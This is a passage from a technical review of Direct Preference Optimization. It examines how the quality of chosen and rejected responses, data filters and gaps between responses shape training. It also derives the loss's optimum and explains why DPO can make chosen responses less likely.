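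This is plausible, but it assumes that DPO makes the chosen response more likely, and the loss can fall as long as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It also treats responses as independent. If the rejected response is good because it is detailed, training against it could make the model less detailed in general, which would make other good responses less likely too. Morimura and colleagues' filter ignores the rejected response, which they name as a limitation.

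### What else the filter changes

The filter removes mostly low-quality pairs, so it widens the average gap between chosen and rejected responses as well as improving the chosen responses. In the AlpacaFarm data for the 1.4B model, the average gap was 2.22 in the high-quality pairs and 1.24 in the low-quality ones. The gap and the quality of the chosen responses also change together in the comparison between DPO on high-quality data and DPO on mixed data.

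The helpfulness data are better evidence for chosen quality. The original responses scored higher than the SFT model's, but the original pairs had a slightly narrower gap between chosen and rejected (1.26 against 1.32), so a shift towards them would not have widened the gap. The filter could still have favoured wide-gap pairs within each source, because a pair with an unusually good chosen response will often have a wide gap.

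Morimura and colleagues allowed filtered DPO twice as many epochs as DPO, but it took fewer training steps in total because the dataset kept shrinking. A run on the Anthropic data took about 2.5 days, compared with 2.8 for ordinary DPO. So extra training can't explain the gains, but the smaller dataset might, if DPO was overfitting to the pairs that the filter removed.

The reward model was trained on the same pairs as the policy, so it added no new preference labels. But it compared the policy's latest responses with the chosen ones, which ordinary DPO never does. Some of the benefit may come from dropping prompts that the policy already handles well and training on the rest, regardless of the absolute quality of their chosen responses.

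Two extra runs would help isolate the effect of chosen quality. Both would drop as many pairs as filtered DPO does before each epoch. The first would drop them at random, which would test the effect of dataset size and training length. The second would select them so that the remaining pairs had the same gaps and mix of prompts as in filtered DPO, but the same average chosen quality as the unfiltered data. If filtered DPO still performed better, better chosen responses would be the most likely reason. Morimura and colleagues compared their method only with unfiltered training. The random version is not hard to run. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), for example, tests a DPO filter against random removal of 5% or 10% of the pairs.

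### Filters for larger models

Later studies, which filtered data for larger models, used conflicting criteria. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) keeps pairs with high-scoring chosen responses. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) keeps the pairs with the widest gaps. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2025) keeps pairs with good rejected responses and narrow gaps. The table shows one result from each, but the results can't be ranked against each other because their scales and baselines differ.

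| Study | What it keeps | Pairs kept | Model | Baseline → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morimura and colleagues | Chosen response at least as good as the policy's own | Fewer every epoch | Pythia 2.8B | Gold reward (helpful) 1.42 → 1.94 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | High-scoring chosen response, good prompt, plausible label | 170,000, from five datasets | Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | Average of 14 benchmarks 53.96 → 54.16 |
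| Deng and colleagues | Widest gaps | 6,000 (10%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC-AlpacaEval 2 28.6 → 30.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Long, high-scoring rejected response and narrow gap | 4,538 of 20,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LC-AlpacaEval 2 48.4 → 57.8 |

Djuhera and colleagues come closest to testing Morimura and colleagues' idea at a larger scale. They pooled five public preference datasets and removed pairs with poor prompts, pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one, and pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For a large dataset of code, they kept only the top fifth. Their baseline was TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets.

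This filter achieved little across eight models. The Llama model in the table gained 0.2 points, a Qwen model gained 0.9, and two of the smaller models did slightly worse than with TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that filtering by quality had removed too many useful examples of some tasks, particularly information seeking and reasoning. They relaxed the filter to admit about 20,000 more pairs, and the resulting dataset beat TuluDPO on all eight models, with Llama reaching 56.04. Most of the improvement on Llama therefore came after they loosened the filter. But the final dataset differs from the first in more than the added pairs, since UltraFeedback's share also fell from 15% to 4%.

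A filter can also require both a minimum quality for the chosen response and a minimum gap between the two responses. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a safety-training filter that drops a pair if the chosen response is unsafe or only marginally safer than the rejected one. The rule is sensible, but if it produced a better model, we couldn't tell which condition mattered. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, allows more imperfection in the chosen response, on the grounds that a large difference between the two responses can still carry a strong signal.

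Very strict filtering doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) requires several evaluators to agree on a pair and keeps about 3.5% of the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.85 on MT-Bench before training, 7.80 after training on the filtered pairs, and 7.55 after ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs, so the filter mostly prevented a decline here.

### Keeping the widest gaps

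Deng and colleagues measure the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model. They also measure the gap in implicit reward, which they get from a 3-billion-parameter model after a short DPO run on 2,000 random pairs. The two measures correlate only weakly, so Deng and colleagues give low priority to any pair where either gap is small.

Unlike Morimura and colleagues, they compare the selected pairs with random subsets of the same size. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 6,000 random UltraFeedback pairs gave an LC-AlpacaEval 2 score of 22.7, compared with 28.6 for all the pairs and 30.0 for the 6,000 selected pairs. Using fewer pairs therefore doesn't help by itself. Across the models they tried, the selected 10% beat the full dataset by between 0.2 points (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) and 8.0 points (Mistral-7B).

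Wide-gap pairs could help DPO for reasons other than the gap itself. Deng and colleagues' theoretical argument is that they are less likely to be mislabeled, because a small scoring error can swap chosen and rejected when two responses are nearly equal. Bad labels are common. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in four of their five datasets. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 83% after training on 2,000 random UltraFeedback pairs, but 26% after training on pairs whose labels a reward model most strongly contradicted. Wide-gap pairs also tend to have better chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues attribute the success of such data to this.

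Other methods do well without favouring wide gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs with a small difference in implicit reward, which it considers harder, and reports better results than selection by margin. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts whose predicted preferences vary most across pairs of responses. This beat selecting the widest reward gaps with each of three reward models, and the advantage was largest with the least reliable one. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model and the training set-up as well as the data. Filtered DPO does take the model into account, because it compares each chosen response with what the current policy can do.

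### Keeping good rejected responses

Yu and colleagues used the rejected response to find and remove bad prompts. They reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to some very poor responses and a wide spread in quality. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They kept a prompt only if its rejected response was longer and scored higher than the median, and the gap in score between the two responses was narrower than the median.

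This produced the 9.4-point gain in the table. The method also raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on LC-AlpacaEval 2 from 54.3 to 67.7 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, from 70.5 to 82.9. The gap condition contributed little to the length-corrected score, since the 8B model reached 57.1 with only the two conditions on the rejected response.

Yu and colleagues also tried each criterion separately, which allows a comparison between filters that keep the same number of pairs. The scores are a reward model's average ratings of the trained model's responses to 470 validation prompts:

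| Pairs kept | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.18305 |
| Half with the best chosen responses | 0.18393 |
| Half with the best rejected responses | 0.18566 |
| Half with the longest rejected responses | 0.18571 |
| Half with the narrowest gaps | 0.18542 |
| Half with the widest gaps | 0.17993 |

Filtering by the chosen response helped, but only about a third as much as filtering by the rejected one. This contradicts Morimura and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because every chosen response here was already the best of 64. Few can have been really weak, so removing them couldn't help much. In Morimura and colleagues' mixed data, half the chosen responses were just the better of two.

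Pairing the best of 64 responses with the worst produces few doubtful labels, so a filter that keeps only wide gaps has few to remove. An especially wide gap in these pairs probably means that the worst response was very bad. This may explain why the result for the widest gaps looks like the opposite of Deng and colleagues' finding.

Yu and colleagues tested whether DPO learns more from good rejected responses by keeping all the prompts and choosing better rejected responses for them. The validation score rose only from 0.1830 to 0.1842 at best, whereas their full filter reached 0.1898. The best version scored 48.2 on LC-AlpacaEval 2, about the same as no filtering, although it gained about three points on both Arena-Hard and WildBench. So a good rejected response seems to be mainly a sign of a good prompt. Later work has used it that way. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) rates each synthetic prompt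 by the lowest score among several responses to it, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reuses Yu and colleagues' criteria to clean up user conversations.

GPT-4 rated 32% of the original prompts as low quality but none of those that passed the full filter, which supports this explanation. Yet when Yu and colleagues had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model judge the prompts directly and trained only on the ones it approved, the LC-AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, to 45.5 or 47.4 depending on the grading scale. Perhaps generating 64 responses to a prompt exposes problems that can't be found by reading the prompt alone, or the filter also selects for something other than prompt quality, such as questions that call for long answers.

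## What does the DPO optimum say about the rejected response?

Filters and dataset swaps change several properties of the pairs at once. A calculation can change one at a time, though it is less realistic. Pan and colleagues derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming unlimited training data and a policy that can represent any distribution. This optimum depends on how much more common each response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, so the formula gives both sides equal importance. The quality of the chosen responses limits the policy's quality only in a special case. The derivation therefore supports putting chosen quality first less strongly than they suggest.

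### Deriving the optimum

We assume that, for a fixed prompt, chosen responses are drawn from a distribution π_c and rejected responses are drawn independently from a distribution π_r. Geng and colleagues' data roughly fit this description, since one generator produced the chosen responses and another produced the rejected ones.

Now take two different responses, a and b. They can form a pair in two ways. With probability π_c(a)π_r(b), a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. With probability π_c(b)π_r(a), it is the other way round. Among all pairs made of a and b, the share in which a is the chosen response is therefore

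$$p=\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)+\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with log(π_c/π_r) as the score of a response. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step in a proof. Bradley–Terry is usually an assumption about how people choose, but here it follows from the independent draws alone.

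DPO has its own prediction for the same share, σ(d), where d is the implicit reward of a minus that of b. The average loss on these pairs is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is smallest when the predicted share equals the real one. That happens for every pair of responses at once if the implicit reward of each response equals log(π_c/π_r) plus a constant. Writing out the implicit reward gives

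$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\log\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}+\text{constant}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where ∝ means that the values still need dividing by their total, so that they add up to one. Pan and colleagues reach this result by a different route, setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each response's probability. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) proves a version for two responses at a time: the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the reference model's ratio times the odds of preferring one to the other, raised to the power 1/β.

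The derivation doesn't refer to human preferences. A response counts as chosen if it came from the pool labeled "chosen", whatever the reason for the label. Pan and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning would reach the same policy with log(π_c/π_r) as the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. This reward measures how much more likely a response is in the chosen pool than in the rejected one, so it tracks quality only as far as the pools differ in quality.

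The formula needs both pools to cover the same responses. If a response occurs only in the chosen pool, the ratio is infinite and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves more probability to that response, so the loss has no minimum. A response that occurs only in the rejected pool ends up with probability zero. For a response in neither pool, the ratio is 0/0 and the loss doesn't determine its probability. Won and colleagues avoid these cases by assuming that every policy gives every response nonzero probability and that the dataset is large enough to cover them all.

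Real preference data break these conditions in several ways. Most prompts come with a single pair, so the same long response almost never appears as both chosen and rejected, and the loss can keep falling for as long as training continues. The draws are often not independent either. Many developers sample responses from one source and let a judge decide which is better, so whether a response is chosen depends on the response it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for two draws from the same sampler. At DPO's optimum, every response's predicted average win rate against the sampled rivals equals its real one. This optimum generally has no explicit formula, and it depends on the sampler unless the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Pan and colleagues' theorem does not cover their own datasets, because they sorted five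 responses by score and paired them by rank, so the draws were not independent.

A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* cites 2026 work showing that limits on the available policies can prevent DPO from representing the reward behind the preferences. So the formula describes the direction in which the data push the policy, but doesn't predict where a training run will stop.

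### Good, medium and bad answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, one good, one medium and one bad. The numbers are invented:

| | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| DPO optimum, beta 1 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
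| DPO optimum, beta 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

For a beta of 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the ratios gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.12, and dividing each by their total, 1.92, gives the optimum. A beta of 0.5 squares the ratios first. A beta of 0.1, a common setting, raises them to the tenth power, which gives the good answer a probability of more than 0.9999.

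The chosen responses in this example are worse on average than what the model already writes. The reference model gives the good answer half the time, but only 30% of the chosen responses do. SFT on the chosen responses would make the model worse because it trains the model to match their distribution. DPO with the same chosen responses makes the model much better because the good answer is three times as common among them as among the rejected responses.

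The medium answer's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.16, even though it is the most common answer in the chosen pool. It is equally common in the rejected pool, so its chosen-to-rejected ratio is 1, and probability shifts from it to an answer with a higher ratio.

### Is chosen quality a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than those responses. They illustrate this with a case in which beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. Then π_r equals π_ref, so the two cancel and leave exactly π_c. In the example, the good answer gets a probability of 0.30, as it would from SFT.

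The case needs both conditions, and Pan and colleagues' main experiments, with a beta of 0.1 and rejected responses from other sources, met neither.

Lowering beta is enough to remove the ceiling. If the rejected responses still come from the reference model but beta is 0.1, the optimum is about 0.0002 for the good answer, 0.32 for the medium one and 0.68 for the bad one, which is far worse than the chosen pool. The bad answer gets the most probability because it has the highest ratio of chosen to rejected share, making up 30% of the chosen responses but only 20% of the reference model's. The same effect helps when the chosen responses are better than the reference model's. With a chosen pool of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the good answer reaches 0.91. A low beta therefore moves the policy past the chosen distribution, in whichever direction the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

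The formula limits the model's responses to the quality of the best chosen response, not the average one. If an answer never occurs in the chosen pool and sometimes occurs in the rejected pool, its probability at the optimum is zero. DPO can therefore make the best chosen answers far more likely than they are in the chosen pool, but it can't produce a better answer that the pool lacks. If Pan and colleagues mean that no single response will be much better than the best chosen ones, the formula supports their claim. It doesn't support the claim that the model's average quality must stay at or below the average of the chosen responses.

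Excellent chosen responses don't guarantee a gain either. If the rejected pool has the same distribution as the chosen pool, every ratio is 1 and the optimum is the reference model. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is consistent with the small gain that Xiao and colleagues got from pairs of almost equally good responses.

Doubling an answer's share of the chosen pool has the same effect on its ratio as halving its share of the rejected pool. So the formula alone can't explain why the quality of chosen responses mattered so much more than the quality of rejected ones in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues need a further argument about where the two pools differ.

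### When do changes to the rejected responses matter?

They argue that changing the rejected pool makes little difference in regions where chosen responses are rare. If two rejected pools differ only in those regions, the ratio there is close to zero with either pool, so both lead to nearly the same policy.

To see this in numbers, add a fourth, terrible answer. The reference model gives the good, medium, bad and terrible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and their shares of the chosen pool are 0.58, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01. The table shows the optimum at a beta of 1 for four different rejected pools:

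| Rejected pool (good, medium, bad, terrible) | Good answer at the optimum | Terrible answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.006 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.3999, 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The second pool replaces many of the first pool's bad answers with terrible ones, but the good answer stays at 0.82. This is the situation Pan and colleagues have in mind, and it is probably common. Once the rejected responses are clearly unlike the chosen ones, making them even worse adds little. Xiao and colleagues' results also level off between average rejected responses and much worse ones.

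In the third pool, half the rejected responses are good answers. This change lowers the good answer to 0.63 because it happens where chosen responses are common.

The last pool shows a less obvious failure. The terrible answer makes up 1% of the chosen responses but is a hundred times rarer among the rejected ones, so its ratio is 100 and it gets 85% of the probability. For the argument to work, a terrible answer must be rare among the chosen responses and considerably more common among the rejected ones. A lower beta makes the problem worse, because the optimum then concentrates on whichever response has the highest ratio, however rarely it occurs.

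This could happen with real generators. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses ends one answer in a hundred with a stock phrase that the model writing the rejected responses hardly ever uses. The phrase barely affects the average quality score of either pool, but its chosen-to-rejected ratio is very large. Ranking the rejected responses by quality, as Pan and colleagues did, would not necessarily change how often they contain such a phrase. So even if their experiments show that the quality of the rejected responses has a small effect, other properties of those responses could still have a large one.

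### Responses that are missing from the data

Pan and colleagues' second theoretical argument for good chosen responses concerns coverage. According to their theorem, if a high-quality response to a prompt never appears in the sampled pairs, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged. If the response does appear, its probability rises when the policy underestimates how often it is preferred to the responses it is compared with, and falls when the policy overestimates this. They conclude that developers must make sure the data contain excellent responses, because DPO cannot otherwise make them more likely.

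The theorem's proof assumes that the implicit reward works like a table with a separate entry for every response. Under this assumption, a training step changes only the entries for responses in the data.

A neural network has no such table. The same parameters determine the probability of every response, so a training step that changes the probability of one response changes the others too. If the chosen responses show their working and the rejected ones don't, the update will probably make the model show its working in answers that aren't in the data, including answers to other prompts, which is what developers want from training. Pan and colleagues measured their own gains on benchmarks with prompts outside the training set, where the theorem, taken literally, would rule out any improvement.

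*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows this sharing by writing out the first training step. All pairs start with the same weight, so the step moves the parameters along the average gradient of the chosen responses minus the average gradient of the rejected ones. The second average depends on which model wrote the rejected responses. Whatever the two pools have in common cancels out, so only their differences change the parameters, which also changes the probability of every other response with similar features. The ratio in the optimum has a similar effect, but it compares whole responses, while the gradient compares features that many responses share.

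Sharing can even make rejected responses more probable, although the loss pushes their probability down. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) studies a version of DPO that weakens this push for rejected responses that are already improbable. In some of its runs with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the rejected responses became more probable during training. The paper attributes this to the update for the chosen responses, which also raised the probability of the rejected ones once the push against them was weak.

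The probabilities of responses absent from the data would change even without shared features, because all probabilities add up to one. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.3 to 0.2 and the rejected one's from 0.2 to 0.05. The total probability of all other responses must then rise from 0.5 to 0.75. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes this shift towards responses outside the data. The loss doesn't prevent it, because it depends only on how the two responses compare with each other. In the three-answer example, a policy could give each answer a tenth of its optimal probability, put the remaining 90% on text that appears in neither pool, and have the same loss.

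A weaker form of the coverage argument still holds. DPO directly changes the probability only of responses in the data. Its effect on an excellent response outside the data depends on how much that response shares the features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. This could let weak pairs improve a strong model, and Geng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, where all examples share the same parameters. But it could also reinforce the wrong features, as with the runaway bold headings in their experiment.

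### Which rejected responses would be ideal?

The formula also works backwards. Instead of asking where given data lead, Won and colleagues ask which rejected responses would lead to a given target policy. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true if the developer has first fine-tuned the model on them. With π_ref in place of π_c, solving for the rejected distribution gives

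$$\pi_r(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

where π* is now the target. The ideal rejected pool contains more of the responses that the target policy should write less often, and fewer of those it should write more often. Won and colleagues prove that, for a given beta, reference model and target, no other rejected distribution leads DPO to the target.

They call the ratio between two policies "differential information". For example, if a policy becomes more likely to write safe sentences, the ratio of its new probabilities to its old ones is high for those sentences. Scaled to sum to one, the ratio is a probability distribution over sentences. Training on the preference data produces the target policy when the step from the rejected distribution to the reference model has the same differential information as the step from the reference model to the target,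 up to the exponent beta.

They present this as a way to resolve a disagreement over whether rejected responses should be much worse than the chosen ones or only slightly worse. Under the formula, the answer depends on beta and on how far the target is from the reference model. In the example, the reference model is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the target is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). At a beta of 1, the ideal rejected distribution is (0.18, 0.35, 0.47), which is clearly worse than the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, it is (0.46, 0.31, 0.22), so the rejected responses should be almost as good as the chosen ones, because the tenth power turns the slight difference into a large one.

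This calculation isn't a reason for developers who use a beta of 0.1 to look for nearly identical pools, because it assumes unlimited data. With one pair per prompt, it would be very hard to tell a share of 0.46 from one of 0.50. Xiao and colleagues trained three of their four models with an even lower beta and still gained little from pairs of nearly equal quality.

Won and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial problem with 32 possible responses. They picked a random reference distribution and made the target a sharper or flatter version of it. They drew the chosen responses from the reference distribution and the rejected ones from the ideal distribution. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference-training methods. This confirms the algebra when its assumptions hold, but a table of 32 numbers doesn't generalise as a language model does.

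Won and colleagues also tested this on real data by training Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, once with the usual implicit reward and once with a version that leaves out the reference model. A reward model gave higher scores to the model trained with the usual reward. They infer that the preferences in these datasets describe how to change the reference model rather than what the finished policy should look like. That is possible, but the higher scores may instead be because the reference model kept training stable.

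The assumption about the chosen responses isn't essential. Solving the general formula for the rejected distribution gives π_r ∝ π_c (π_ref/π*)^β, which is a valid distribution for any chosen pool that covers all the responses. For the example's mediocre chosen pool and the same target, with a beta of 1, the rejected distribution needed is 0.09, 0.37 and 0.55. So a chosen pool of any average quality could in principle lead to any target, given suitable rejected responses.

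In practice nobody can sample from the ideal distribution, because its formula contains the target policy, which is what training is meant to produce. Won and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest approximating the target policy in several rounds with the help of strong teacher models. That would bring high-quality responses back into the process, but to guide the choice of rejected responses.

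## Why can DPO make the chosen response less likely?

In many DPO runs, the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one, because the model uses the same parameters for both and the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is often harmless, but it doesn't fit the simplest account of DPO, in which the model improves by learning to repeat the chosen responses.

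*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities from a DPO run with GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Pass over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Lead of chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen responses lost 61 units of log-probability, which made them more than 10²⁶ times less likely. The rejected ones lost 178, so the chosen responses' lead over them still grew by 117. At a beta of 0.1, that adds 11.7 to the difference in implicit reward, which is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

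A thousand passes is extreme, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports displacement after only five or six. On the Anthropic data, the chosen responses lost 11.9 units with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 6.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With LLaMA-7B they lost only 0.06, and on UltraFeedback they gained 1.1. So displacement is common but not inevitable, and model size alone doesn't explain it.

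### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO with a single prompt and one-word answers, and the chosen answer became less likely. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

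A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose its internal state is a single number h, and each word's score is h times that word's fixed weight. The network exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities.

| Word | Weight | Probability at h = 0 | Probability at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

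The score of "No" exceeds that of "Never" by exactly h, so DPO raises h. The loss falls because "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never". But "No" has lost two-thirds of its probability to "Yes", because raising h also increases the score of "Yes" relative to that of "No".

If every word had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would always become more likely. "No" can therefore become less likely only because the words' scores depend on shared parameters. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-word answers. The chosen word loses more probability when its weights resemble the rejected word's, and the words that gain the most probability have weights that align with the difference between the chosen and rejected words' weights.

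For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here H_c and H_r are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, but in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, didn't predict the losses.

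### Where does the probability go?

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call displacement catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses, as happened when they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

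The paper's most worrying example involved training models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused 74.4% of the training prompts, so when it wrote two responses to a prompt, both were often refusals. A reward model then picked one as chosen. After DPO, the model refused only 33.4% of them. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the lowest length-corrected similarity scores prevented the drop.

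This gives developers a reason to pair responses that differ somewhat, although responses with similar internal vectors aren't necessarily similar in quality. It may help explain why Xiao and colleagues gained so little from pairs of almost equally good responses, and why pairing responses from two very strong models can do harm.

Lost probability can also collect on whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, each with its own score, and training only pushes down the last one. The gradient raises every other score in proportion to that word's probability, so the most likely word's score rises most. One large step changes the probabilities to 0.79, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.003. The most likely word gains far more than the rejected word loses, and the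 difference comes from the two words in between.

In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this effect where both pushes act on the same word choice. But two long responses soon diverge, and after that the downward push acts in contexts where the chosen response provides no upward push to offset it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured the result on its Pythia model and found that the most likely outputs gained 5.9 units of log-probability, while unrelated responses lost 27.6.

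### Can this still be imitation?

SFT would make the chosen responses more likely, so the drop in their likelihood under DPO counts against the view that DPO mainly imitates them. The model could still be learning to write *like* the chosen responses without becoming more likely to repeat them word for word, and exact wording is a strict test for a response of several hundred words. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses also became less likely on test data.

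Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. If SFT on the chosen responses comes first and fits them perfectly, they follow the reference model's own distribution, and the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. So any change to the policy lowers the average. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument to Rafailov and colleagues, along with the conclusion that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely. That conclusion is too strong when the fit is imperfect, as the LLaMA-7B results show. But when the fit is perfect, imitating the chosen responses can't improve the policy further, so any improvement has to come from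 moving away from their distribution.

The quality of the chosen responses still matters because they determine the direction of the contrast. Better chosen responses may move the model towards better writing even as they themselves become less likely. Pan and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they show that better chosen responses help but don't show that the model copies them.

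### Which response dominates the update?

Morimura and colleagues calculate that the chosen response's probability changes more, while *Rethinking DPO* argues that the rejected response dominates. The two seem to conflict because they measure different things, though both start from correct derivatives.

Let w be the weight on a pair in the DPO gradient. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size:

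$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\pi_c}=-\beta w,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\pi_r}=+\beta w$$

With respect to the probabilities themselves, they are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_c}=-\frac{\beta w}{\pi_c},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_r}=+\frac{\beta w}{\pi_r}$$

so the less likely response has the larger derivative. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected one. *Rethinking DPO* relies on this.

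But training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. Morimura and colleagues assume that the gradients of the two log-probabilities have the same length and are at right angles. Each step then changes both log-probabilities equally, in opposite directions. The same change in log-probability moves a probability of 0.4 four times as far as one of 0.1, so now the *chosen* response changes more. The table compares the possibilities for a small step:

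| What the step adjusts | Change in rejected when chosen rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|
| The two probabilities directly | −0.04 |
| The two log-probabilities independently | −0.0025 |
| A separate score for every response | −0.0046 |
| The shared parameters of a network | No fixed value; the chosen response may fall |

Morimura and colleagues' argument supports a local claim that, under their assumptions, the probability of the more likely response changes more in absolute terms. They found that the assumptions largely held for 16 GPT-2 responses to the prompt "Let's talk about". But a chosen and a rejected answer to the same question may resemble each other far more than responses to such an open prompt do. It also doesn't follow from this claim that low-quality chosen responses do more damage than misjudged rejected ones. For long responses, with log-probabilities around −250, absolute changes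 in probability are extremely small.

*Rethinking DPO* correctly says that the loss can approach zero through changes to the rejected response's probability alone, whatever nonzero probability the chosen one has. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 1 adds only 0.9 to its log-probability, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. At a beta of 0.1, an implicit-reward lead of 2 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to grow by 20, so at least 19 of that must come from the rejected response. Long, improbable chosen responses have much more room to rise. The paper goes too far in concluding that updates become unbounded as the rejected response's probability, π_r, approaches zero, because a network's probability changes in proportion to its current value, which cancels the 1/π_r in the derivative.

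### Does preventing the fall help?

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the lead whenever the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

$$\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\hat r(y_c)\big)$$

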